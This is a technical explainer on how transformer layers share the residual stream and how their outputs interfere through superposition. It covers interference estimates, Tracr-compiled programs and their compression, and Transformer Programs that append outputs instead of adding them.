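# Shared residual streams and interference between the layers of a transformer

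## How layers share one stream, and when their outputs interfere

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, the residual stream is a vector of fixed width that runs through the whole network. Each layer reads its input from this vector and adds its output to it, and the layers have no other way to pass information to one another. Because the layers produce far more outputs than the vector has dimensions, these outputs overlap. A layer that reads one output therefore also picks up part of the others, an error that researchers call interference.

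Interference matters mainly to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers use a trained network's weights and internal values to work out what it computes. Someone who inspects the stream sees only the total, not what each layer contributed. Many of the small models that researchers build for study avoid this problem because each layer or variable has its own dimensions. Whether findings from such models carry over to ordinary ones, and whether engineers could build ordinary ones the same way, depends on how much of the difficulty comes from sharing the stream.

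### Transformers and the residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is the stream width. The width is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a standard test case, and 4,096 in the larger research model Pythia-6.9B. A stack of blocks then processes these vectors. Each block starts with an attention layer, which has several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. For each token, it takes a weighted average over that token and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on their content, and computes an output from the average. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows and processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting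 number to get the activations of the layer's neurons, and multiplies these by a second matrix to get back to width d. An MLP layer typically has four neurons per stream dimension, so each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072.

Neither kind of layer replaces the vector that it receives. If x_l is the stream before layer l, and F_l is the function that the layer computes, the stream after it is

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l).

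Attention and MLP layers each perform one such addition, so a block advances the index by two. *ResBM* (2026), a paper on splitting models across slow network links, shows this in its notation. When people say GPT-2 small has 12 layers, they mean 12 blocks, which make 24 additions. The word "sublayer", for a single attention or MLP layer, is useful where the difference matters.

The stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, breaks this sum down further, into exactly one term for each component that has written so far, with nothing left over. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the stream its current interpretation as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear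 map, after a normalization step that rescales the vector, and writes to it by adding the result of another linear map. Anything a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. The stream also has no natural axes, because the model would behave exactly as before if the stream were rotated and every matrix that touches it were adjusted to match. Its 768 numbers therefore have no particular meaning individually, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

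Layers read from and write to the stream linearly, so if an earlier layer writes through a matrix W_O and a later layer reads through a matrix W_I, the product W_I W_O gives how strongly each output of the first feeds each input of the second. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. They connect every pair of layers, however far apart. For two single neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product of the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction. Wang counts about 620 million such neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, and no arrangement of directions in 768 dimensions could set all the unneeded virtual weights to zero. Some virtual weights exist only because two directions happen to overlap, and these are called interference weights.

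### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this token is a verb". Most work on interference assumes that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. If feature j has the unit direction f_j and is present with strength a_j, the stream is the weighted sum x = Σ a_j f_j. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. When a model uses these to represent more than d features, the features are in superposition.

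Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress a list of synthetic features into fewer dimensions and then recover it, ending with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity, or how rarely each feature was present. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As they became rarer, it began to represent more of them along overlapping directions, because the benefit of keeping extra features then outweighed the occasional error.

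These features were synthetic and the experimenters knew them in advance, which nobody does for a real language model. Even so, some superposition in the stream looks hard to avoid. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* notes that the embedding alone must fit about 50,000 tokens into 768 dimensions while letting later layers tell them apart.

### How large the interference is

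Suppose a layer wants the strength of feature i and reads along its direction. It gets

f_i · x = a_i + Σ_(j≠i) a_j (f_i · f_j).

The first term is the correct answer, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature changes the reading in proportion to its strength and its overlap with f_i. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calls the two parts signal and cross-talk.

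To see how large the cross-talk gets, suppose that the directions are random. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions each of them averages 1/d. The overlap f_i · f_j is just the coordinate of one random unit vector along another, which means that it averages zero and its square averages 1/d. If k features of strength 1 are active, including the one of interest, then k − 1 independent overlaps add to the reading. Their variances add up to (k − 1)/d, and the error has a standard deviation of about

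√((k − 1)/d).

For 50 active features this comes to 0.25 at a width of 768 and to 0.11 at a width of 4,096. (The 50 is only an illustration. There is no agreed figure for real models.)

That difference has a large effect on how often a layer detects features that are absent. Suppose 50 of 10,000 possible features are active, and a layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. At width 768, about one absent feature in 40 would pass this threshold by accident, giving some 250 false positives, five times the number of active features. At width 4,096, only about three absent features in a million would pass.

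Choosing better directions would not help much on average. For n unit directions in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of n(n − d)/d on the total squared overlap over all ordered pairs. With 10,000 features and 768 dimensions, the best possible arrangement has 92% of the average squared overlap of random directions, which would lower the standard deviation of the error by about 4%. Training therefore can't reduce the total much below that of random directions, but it can change which features overlap, and it makes sense to let two features share space if they rarely occur together. Trained weights are far from random. Wang compared the directions that attention heads write to and read from in seven models. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs differed from chance by more than two standard deviations, some because their directions overlapped much more and others because they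 were closer to right angles than chance would give. The formula estimates the interference from crowding if nothing counteracts it, but the interference in a real model has to be measured.

The nonlinear functions inside the layers also remove some of the error. If two features lie along the same line in opposite directions, one appears as a positive number and the other as a negative one, and two ReLUs can read both correctly as long as only one is present at a time. *200 cop in mi exploring polysemanticity and superposition*, a list of open research problems, calls this easier case alternating interference. It calls the case where both features are present simultaneous interference, and this is where the toy models mostly fail. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both occur together on only 0.01%. But this filtering happens inside the layers that read the stream, while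 the stream itself is a plain sum that keeps all of the overlap. A researcher who inspects the stream therefore has to deal with errors that the model may have learned to filter out.

### Addition alone is not the cause

It would be natural to blame the interference on the fact that layers add their outputs together. Some designs append them instead: each output becomes a new set of dimensions at the end of the stream, and nothing ever lands on top of anything else. Researchers call this concatenation. But it is a special case of addition. Appending b to a gives the same vector as padding both with zeros and adding them:

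[a, b] = [a, 0] + [0, b].

In *Efficient Ladder-style DenseNets for Semantic Segmentation of Large Images*, Krešo, Krapac and Šegvić (2019) used this argument to relate two families of image networks, ResNets and DenseNets. ResNets add each unit's output to its input, while DenseNets append it. A ResNet block can reproduce a DenseNet block if it is as wide as the DenseNet block's final output and each unit writes to its own range of positions, with zeros everywhere else.

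So layers can add to the stream without interfering as long as their writes fit into separate dimensions. People who set a transformer's weights by hand rely on this. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares such a model to a simple program in which each layer sets one or more components of the stream, each component is set exactly once, and later layers can read all of them. In the formula above, f_i · f_j is then zero whenever the two features come from different layers.

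The equivalence also holds in the other direction if the stream is wide enough. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) note that summed attention outputs may overlap, making it hard to tell which part of the stream holds which information. They instead use a transformer that appends each layer's output to the stream, and prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer, provided that the stream can grow with depth. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes its appended stream as equivalent to a very wide ordinary one in which all activations become almost orthogonal.

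Whether layers' outputs interfere depends on the stream's width and how training uses it. The outputs have to overlap if the stream is too narrow. A wider stream has room to keep them separate, but nothing in an ordinary transformer's design enforces this, so its layers could still write to overlapping directions. Concatenating the outputs instead of adding them keeps them separate by design.

### Outputs and dimensions in GPT-2 small

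The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, far too few to give every output written into it its own orthogonal direction. In each of the model's 12 blocks, the attention heads have 768 output dimensions in total, and the MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. That makes 3,840 outputs per block and 46,080 in the whole model, or 60 for each dimension of the stream.

Widening the model would not change the ratio, because the number of heads and neurons normally grows with the stream. Each block adds about five outputs per dimension at any width, so the ratio depends on depth. Elhage and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2021 for a 50-layer transformer, counting only neurons. At layer 25, the layers below have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the layers above. The researchers expected a stream vector at this layer to be unusually hard to interpret, which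 was a large part of their reason for working with virtual weights instead of the stream itself. A wider stream still reduces the error from a given number of active features, as the comparison between 768 and 4,096 dimensions showed. But a larger model probably also represents more features, and how these two effects balance is an empirical question.

The ratio measures only potential demand, because many neurons are inactive on any given token, several may write nearly the same thing, and an output is not the same as a feature. One recent measurement suggests that a stream can have space left over. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) estimated how many dimensions account for most of the variation in the stream of a model of width 768. Excluding a few coordinates with extremely high variance, the estimate was about 170 to 195 in the middle layers. Four neighboring layers together used 183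 dimensions, hardly more than the 175 used by the largest alone, so the layers shared one region of the stream. The paper treats the remaining 580 or so dimensions as free for connections that a researcher inserts by hand, but they may not be empty. Its measure, the participation ratio, gives most weight to directions with high variance, so many weak or rare features would barely register. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that layers use separate dimensions to avoid interference until the stream is full.

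Keeping the layers' outputs completely separate would require a much wider stream and many more weights. The 24 sublayers and the embedding each produce a vector of width 768, so giving each its own dimensions would take 25 × 768 = 19,200 dimensions. If the 50 active features of the earlier example were spread evenly, with two in each block of 768 dimensions, the typical error would fall from 0.25 to about 0.04. However, the last MLP layer would have to read from 18,432 dimensions instead of 768. Its first matrix alone would contain about 57 million weights, nearly half of the 124 million in all of GPT-2 small.

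### Three kinds of overlap

The error in that example fell to about 0.04 rather than zero because giving each sublayer a separate place removes only one source of overlap. Overlap has at least three sources, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others.

Features can overlap within the output of a single layer. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that write into 768 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be at right angles, even if no other layer uses those dimensions. The embedding has the same problem with its 50,000 tokens. Attention is less constrained, since the heads of one layer have 768 output dimensions in total and could in principle all write at right angles to each other.

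The shared stream adds overlap between the writes of different layers. In the 60-to-1 ratio, this overlap accounts for the factor of 12 that comes from stacking blocks, and the outputs of a single block account for the remaining factor of 5. A separated stream eliminates the overlap between layers.

The third kind occurs inside the MLP layers, before they write to the stream. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features instead of the single recognizable one that interpretability researchers would like. A layer may compute more features than it has neurons, so its neurons have to represent several each. Nanda's glossary distinguishes this "neuron superposition", which concerns computation, from the stream's "bottleneck superposition", which concerns only storage. A model without a shared stream could have just as much neuron superposition.

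Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, and a rotation would separate the features without loss. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y, using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Each neuron looks polysemantic to someone who tests x and y separately, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has room for both. Shi and colleagues also review work in which random initialization led to several features sharing a neuron, even though the networks had enough neurons for all of them. So a design that separates the stream and still has polysemantic neurons has not necessarily failed. It may have removed the overlap between layers but left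 the polysemanticity that has other causes.

### Nine cases

The evidence on how much the shared stream contributes comes from nine lines of work, which vary different parts of the arrangement.

- Tracr is a compiler that converts short programs into transformer weights and reserves space in the stream for every variable. Since the program is known, it can show what a transformer looks like without interference, and what changes when the variables have to share fewer dimensions.
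- Transformer Programs and the disentangled transformer append outputs instead of adding them. Unlike Tracr's models they learn from data, so they can test whether training works with a separated stream and how wide that stream has to be.
- Theorists have constructed networks that pack many small circuits into one set of weights. With these one can calculate how errors grow from layer to layer, which is difficult to isolate in a trained model.
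- Studies of interference weights in a toy model and in a one-layer language model look at a setting where the writes of successive blocks cannot collide. Any interference they find must have another source.
- Measurements on trained language models can show whether layers divide the stream between them or clear space in it, and so whether the 60-to-1 ratio translates into real crowding.
- Image networks come in versions that add, append or do neither. They offer a test of whether polysemantic neurons become rarer when there is no shared stream.
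- The Dual-Stream Transformer stores attention outputs and MLP outputs in separate places. It is a language model, which makes it possible to state the price of partial separation as a loss in prediction accuracy.
- Hyper-connections replace the one stream with several. As *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains, this increases the total width while each layer goes on computing at its old width. The design can test what additional room does when nothing forces the layers to keep apart.
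- Models with sparse weights keep the ordinary shared stream but set most of the connections to it to zero. They can show whether limiting which components read and write each dimension achieves the same end as giving each layer its own space.

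## Tracr: compiled programs with a reserved space for every variable

Tracr, the first of the nine cases, is a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights and reserves space in the residual stream for every variable. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built it to give interpretability researchers models whose inner workings they already know. They also compressed some of these models into narrower streams, which shows what changes when the variables have to share space.

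### The RASP language

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* to express only computations that fit a transformer's structure. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each token. Every program starts with `tokens`, the input, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

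A program can derive new sequences in two ways. Elementwise operations compute each value from other values at the same position, as an MLP layer does. The operations `select` and `aggregate` together move information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, `select` marks the positions that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions. If `select` marks the first two entries of [10, 20, 30] for a position, that position receives 15.

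RASP programmers don't have to decide which dimension holds which intermediate result. Weiss and colleagues used their programs to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, then trained ordinary transformers to imitate the attention patterns. Tracr produces the weights directly, so it has to assign every variable a place in the stream.

### From program to weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps.

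1. It traces the program and draws a graph with a node for each operation, running from the tokens and positions to the final output.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are, though it may include values that never occur.
3. It translates each node separately into a piece of network. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
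4. It assigns these pieces to layers, so that each one comes after the pieces whose results it needs.
5. It builds the residual stream by placing the spaces of all variables side by side. Each variable gets an orthogonal subspace that no other variable uses anywhere in the network.
6. It converts the result into weight matrices and sets the width and depth of the transformer to fit.

The size of a variable's subspace depends on how the variable is encoded. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and zeros in the others (a "one-hot" code). A numerical variable gets one dimension, which holds its value.

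The fifth step removes interference by setting every overlap f_i · f_j between different variables to zero, so a layer that reads a variable gets exactly what an earlier layer wrote. The values of a categorical variable don't overlap either, since each has its own dimension. The MLPs that handle categorical variables work as lookup tables, with separate hidden units for each input value or, if there are two inputs, for each pair of values.

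Tracr thus removes all three kinds of overlap: within a layer's output, between layers, and inside the MLPs. Its compiled models prove that a transformer can work without any of them. But because Tracr removes all three together, comparing a compiled model with an ordinary one can't show how much of the difference comes from the shared stream. Comparing an ordinary model with a Transformer Program, which is similar but trained instead of compiled, comes closer to showing this.

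Compiled models also lack the normalization step that ordinary transformers apply before each layer. Normalization rescales the whole vector by a factor that depends on everything in it, so changing one variable changes the values a layer reads for all the others, even when their directions are at right angles. Separate dimensions alone would therefore not make the variables of an ordinary transformer fully independent. *The Transformer Cookbook* describes this problem for a construction that needs to normalize only four components, and solves it by adding a linear map that masks out the rest.

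### A 14-dimensional example

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which consist of one-hot codes for the token (including a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence) and its position, and a constant 1 that the layers use as an offset. The other two hold the variables the program computes, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

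The first attention layer does nothing, and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes to `is_x`, which becomes 1, 0, 0, 1 for the input x, a, c, x. At each position, the second attention layer selects that position and all earlier ones, averages `is_x` over them, and writes the result to `frac_prevs`, which becomes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the model reads its answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension. Someone inspecting the stream after any layer can see each variable's value without separating it from the rest.

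This clarity requires many dimensions. The `is_x` dimension is empty until the first MLP layer writes to it, and nothing reads it after the second attention layer, but Tracr reserves it from beginning to end. One-hot codes can take up many more dimensions in larger programs. If a `select` condition depends on a combination of two variables with ten values each, the program has to create a variable for the pair, which takes up 100 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues gave this inefficiency as one reason the compiler doesn't create such variables automatically.

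### Writing only to empty components

Tracr writes to each component of the residual stream only once, which automates a practice used when setting weights by hand. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, people typically do this when they don't need to keep the stream narrow. Each layer then adds only to components that are still zero, so the residual connection stores the new number.

A layer can also replace old contents, but it has to remove them. An MLP can do this with two extra neurons per dimension, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for any number x. The layer uses these neurons to reconstruct the old value, then outputs the new value minus the old one, so only the new value remains in the stream.

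*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a later compiler whose programs can contain loops. Its compiled models use the same weights in every layer, so an attention head writes to the same variable each time it runs. The compiler therefore adds rules that make the MLP layer reset every attention output to an empty value before the next attention layer writes. Successive writes can share dimensions without interference if the model clears those dimensions in between, so the width a program needs depends on how much it must hold at once as well as on how much it writes in total.

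When width does matter, constructors can accept some overlap. One-hot codes for 50,000 items take 50,000 dimensions. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a formula for random codes that are almost orthogonal. By this formula, about 2,200 dimensions are enough to keep every overlap below 1/4 with near certainty. An attention head that looks up an item then gives the right one a score of at least 3/4 and all others at most 1/4. If the head puts all its weight on the highest score, it retrieves exactly the right item, without interference in its output.

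### Putting the sharing back

Lindner and colleagues compressed the stream from its original width D to a smaller width d to see what happens when Tracr's variables lose their reserved dimensions. They used a single matrix W with D rows and d columns. The model applies W whenever a layer writes to the stream and applies the transpose, Wᵀ, whenever a layer reads from it. Training changes only W.

Each row of W is the direction that represents one of the original dimensions in the narrow stream. A value that passes through the stream is multiplied by W and then by Wᵀ, so the combined effect is multiplication by the D × D matrix WWᵀ. Its diagonal entries give how much of each variable survives, and its off-diagonal entries are the overlaps that cause interference.

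Training minimizes the sum of two losses, with equal weight:

L = L_out + L_layer, where L_layer = Σ_i (h_i − ĥ_i)².

L_out measures the difference between the final outputs of the original and compressed models. In L_layer, h_i and ĥ_i are the two models' outputs at layer i, so this term penalizes a compressed model whose layer outputs differ from the original's, even if its final output is correct.

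`frac_prevs` works about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and gets worse below 6. Lindner and colleagues examined W at a width of 8. The three variables that matter most (the input dimension for x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept separate dimensions, although `is_x` overlapped with the input dimension for x, probably because both carry nearly the same information. The dimensions for the letters a, b and c disappeared, since the program only needs to know whether a token is an x. The position codes overlapped. A token is never in two positions at once, so this fits the earlier toy models, in which features that rarely occur together shared space.

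Much of the saving therefore came from discarding inputs that the program never needed, and only part from sharing. By contrast, principal component analysis, a standard method, keeps the directions along which the data vary most, whether or not the program uses them. At the same width, it failed to single out the variables needed for the task.

The second compressed program, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, which gives the number's position in the sorted list. It stores this position in the variable `target_pos`, and a second attention layer then moves each number to its place. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original model stayed at about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions.

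Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`. The original model stores this variable as a one-hot code, with one dimension for each position. The compressed model seemed to represent the position by the size of a number in a single dimension. The encoding changed even though training could modify only one matrix and L_layer penalized this kind of departure from the original model. The compiler's labels were therefore no longer a reliable description of the model, and a researcher who looked for five or ten separate position features in the narrow stream would not find them.

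### Measuring superposition in compressed programs

Neither experiment showed whether the compressed models represented more features than they had dimensions. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this and applied it to compressed Tracr models.

They begin with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry counts as a candidate feature. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

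F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of dimensions N gives the measure of superposition. A ratio above 1 means the features need more dimensions than the model has. In 100 toy models with known structure, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values the researchers computed directly from the weights.

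Bereska and colleagues tested a program that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it, on inputs of up to five tokens. They compressed the compiled models much as Lindner and colleagues had, but added a ReLU after the compression, which can remove small amounts of interference. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the compiled sorting model had about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers of effective features, so the reversal task did not require most of the compiled model's width, which came from Tracr reserving a separate space for every variable.

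As the stream became narrower, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose toward 1 and then stopped. Once there was about one dimension per effective feature, further narrowing also reduced the number of features, and the models eventually failed without reaching real superposition. This surprised the researchers, who had expected to use compression to produce models with different known amounts of superposition.

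They attribute this to the tasks lacking the sparsity that superposition depends on, since a program that reverses or sorts a sequence uses nearly the same variables on every input. `frac_prevs`, which they did not test, illustrates the problem. At a position with an x, five of its 14 dimensions are active: the token, its position, the constant, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. That is 36%, compared with 0.5% in the earlier example of 50 active features out of 10,000. With five active features of strength 1 and random directions in six dimensions, the typical error would be √(4/6), or about 0.8, nearly as large as the signal. In a model that small, variables that are used together have to be almost at right angles.

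The absolute counts depend on how well the autoencoder works and on its settings, so Bereska and colleagues generally recommend using them only for comparisons. They think the counts may be meaningful here, though, because performance broke down about where space would run out according to the measure. They measured only the final layer. The result is consistent with the overlapping position codes in `frac_prevs`, since some directions can overlap even when there are fewer effective features than dimensions.

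### Compiled programs as test cases

Tracr's main use is to test interpretability methods. Researchers usually can't check a method's explanation of a trained model, but they can compare its explanation of a compiled model with the source program. Lindner and colleagues warned that passing such a test should count only as a "minimum bar". Every variable lies along its own axis, so a method could succeed by reading one coordinate at a time. Rotating the stream would remove this shortcut, but the variables would still be orthogonal.

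In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) considered compiled models too unrealistic for evaluating interpretability methods, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. Compressing the stream with one matrix doesn't solve this, because components that were entirely zero remain so. The researchers instead trained new transformers to follow 85 Tracr programs, and one more to follow a circuit that others had found in GPT-2 small. During training, they replaced an internal value in both the program and the network with the value it would have on another input, and trained the network to give the same output as the program. They also penalized the network when its output changed after they replaced the value of a component that should play no role.

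The weights of the resulting models looked much more like those of normally trained ones, and this affected which methods did well. Earlier evaluations on a few tasks, some of them compiled with Tracr, had found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, two methods for locating the parts of a network that perform a task. ACDC intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts it can remove. On 16 of the new models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). Some of its advantage may be due to the training method, which left the models with very small gradients.

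However, the models with more realistic weights still did not show superposition. Gupta and colleagues note that the models have too few features to show it because each performs a single task. For that reason, they didn't test sparse autoencoders. A test with known answers would be most useful for these tools, which researchers use to separate overlapping features.

Researchers still use RASP programs as a source of known answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tries to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 variants of each. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting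 algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score depends on how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, so it gains little from variables that lie along the axes. But the test still provides little evidence about networks with many more features than dimensions.

Compression has not reliably added interference to compiled models while preserving their known variables. It changed one of those variables in `sort_unique`, and in the programs that Bereska and colleagues tested, it broke the model before superposition set in. A better test would need a program with many variables, few of them active at once, and a check that the compressed model still uses the original encodings. Until then, a method's failure on a compiled model is more informative than its success, because interference can't explain the failure and success doesn't show that the method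 can handle interference.

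## Appending instead of adding: Transformer Programs and the disentangled transformer

Transformer Programs and the disentangled transformer learn their weights from data, and keep their layers' outputs separate by appending them instead of adding them together. A Transformer Program also restricts every layer to simple discrete operations, so researchers can convert the trained model into Python code. The disentangled transformer has ordinary attention but no MLP layers, and theorists use it to prove what a model learns during training.

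### How a Transformer Program reads and writes

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) wanted models with the clear variables of a compiled program without having to write the program first. In the simplest version of their design, every variable takes one of k values and occupies k dimensions as a one-hot code. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position.

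An attention head reads from the stream three times. It forms a query from the current token and a key from each token it can attend to, compares them to determine where to attend, and copies a value from there. In an ordinary transformer, each of these reads is a linear map that can mix all dimensions of the stream. In a Transformer Program, each read has a gate, a list with one entry per variable. One entry is 1 and the others are 0, so each read passes exactly one variable to the head.

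The head then applies a matching rule, a k × k table that assigns one key value to each query value. It copies the chosen variable from the nearest position that matches, or from the beginning-of-sequence token if none does. Because it copies from a single position, its output is again a variable with k possible values, and the model appends it to the stream as k new dimensions. With L layers of H heads each, the final width is

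(2 + L × H) × k.

A model with two layers, one head per layer and k = 10 ends with 40 dimensions. The width grows linearly with the number of heads, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and the same k would end with 1,460.

Friedman and colleagues added two more components for harder tasks, and the model appends their outputs as well. Numerical heads add up values over all matching positions, which lets them count, and each writes its result to one dimension. MLP layers use two variables to look up a new one, which requires a table of k² entries if each input can take k values.

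### Training discrete choices

Gradient descent improves a model through many small changes to its weights, but a gate that must be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a soft version of each gate with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The model learns a score φ for each variable, adds random noise g, and computes

gate = softmax((φ + g) / τ),

where softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. Ignoring the noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a gate of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at a temperature of 3, so the head reads a blend of three variables. At a temperature of 0.01, the gate is almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. Training starts at 3 and gradually lowers the temperature to 0.01. The matching rules and the choice of position go through the same process.

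After training, the researchers keep the most likely option for every choice and convert the result to Python. Each head becomes a function with a series of if-statements, and a programmer can step through it with an ordinary debugger.

In their first example, the model reads alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, and has to give the number that followed the last letter when it appeared before (here 1). A model with two layers of one head each solved the task perfectly on new sequences. In the code, the first head copies the previous token into the stream at each position. The second head attends to a position whose copied token matches the current letter and retrieves the number there. Elhage and colleagues had described this two-step mechanism, called an induction head, in ordinary transformers in 2021, so training found the same algorithm in a stream where no two variables overlap.

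### Results against standard transformers

Friedman and colleagues then trained programs on seven tasks from the paper that introduced RASP, with sequences of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket-matching tasks. On five of the seven, the best program got more than 99% of output tokens right. On the other two, the best programs got 98.4% for "double histogram", which involves counting how many different tokens occur as often as the current one, and 75.7% for ranking tokens by frequency.

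In a comparison at different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, possibly because the programs have a built-in counting operation. Both designs got worse as the tasks grew, but the programs declined faster and were more than 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting.

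On language tasks the two designs were much closer. In named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organizations in a text), the best Transformer Program had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. In text classification, the program scored lower than the standard transformer on question types (85.6% against 88.6%) and news topics (90.8% against 91.7%), and slightly higher on the sentiment of film reviews (77.9% against 77.2%) and on telling subjective from objective sentences (93.0% against 92.3%).

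These are easy tests of language ability. On three of the four classification tasks, a simple model that ignores word order came within 1.2 points of the program. In the entity task, the standard transformer's stream had 128 dimensions throughout, while the program's grew from about that many to more than 700, because each of its 16 heads and two MLP layers appended 32. The extra width alone may not explain the result, though, since the researchers also tried standard models with 256 dimensions and the 128-dimensional one performed best.

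The language models also had some overlap. One-hot codes for their 10,000-word vocabulary would have been too wide, so Friedman and colleagues described each word by several learned variables. Four variables with 32 values each take up only 128 dimensions but allow about a million combinations. Words that share a value overlap, and some of the learned groups are hard to interpret. One value stood for countries such as Australia, France and Spain, but another covered "during", "leader", "quoted", "manager" and "came". The second value resembles a polysemantic neuron, even though each variable has its own dimensions in the stream. Appending removes the overlap between layers, but the vocabulary still has to fit in a limited space.

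### An audit of the learned programs

The accuracy figures for the RASP tasks count individual output tokens, so a program can score well even if most of its full answers contain an error. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 models on the seven tasks and two versions of addition, and also measured how often the full answer was correct. The table gives their best results in percent, before and after they changed the training.

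| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers | Correct answers after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 |
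| Addition with position hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 |

Addition improved mainly after Lee and colleagues asked for more training examples and rebalanced the lengths of the numbers, which raised the share of correct answers to 58.48%. The final 76.30% also involved a larger model, with 24 heads per layer instead of 16. The 57.60% for frequency ranking comes from a soft model, before its conversion to discrete choices, and from a test set with more ties.

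A program could score 100% on a sample of test inputs and still be wrong. Given six 3s, the original sorting program returned a 1 and five 3s. The histogram program, which should label each token with the number of times it occurs, failed on an input of seven 4s. It labeled each 4 with a 6, although the code showed that it had counted seven correctly. The output layer could only choose labels from 1 to 6, because no training example had required a 7. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs require a 7, one for each symbol, so a random sample is likely to miss them. Lee and colleagues added examples with high counts and retrained five models, all of which then answered every possible input correctly. For sorting, only one of five retrained models did so.

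The cause of the histogram error was easy to find because the count had its own dimension in the stream. The researchers could see that the count was right and that the mistake happened afterward. In an ordinary transformer, they would first have had to separate the count from everything else in the stream.

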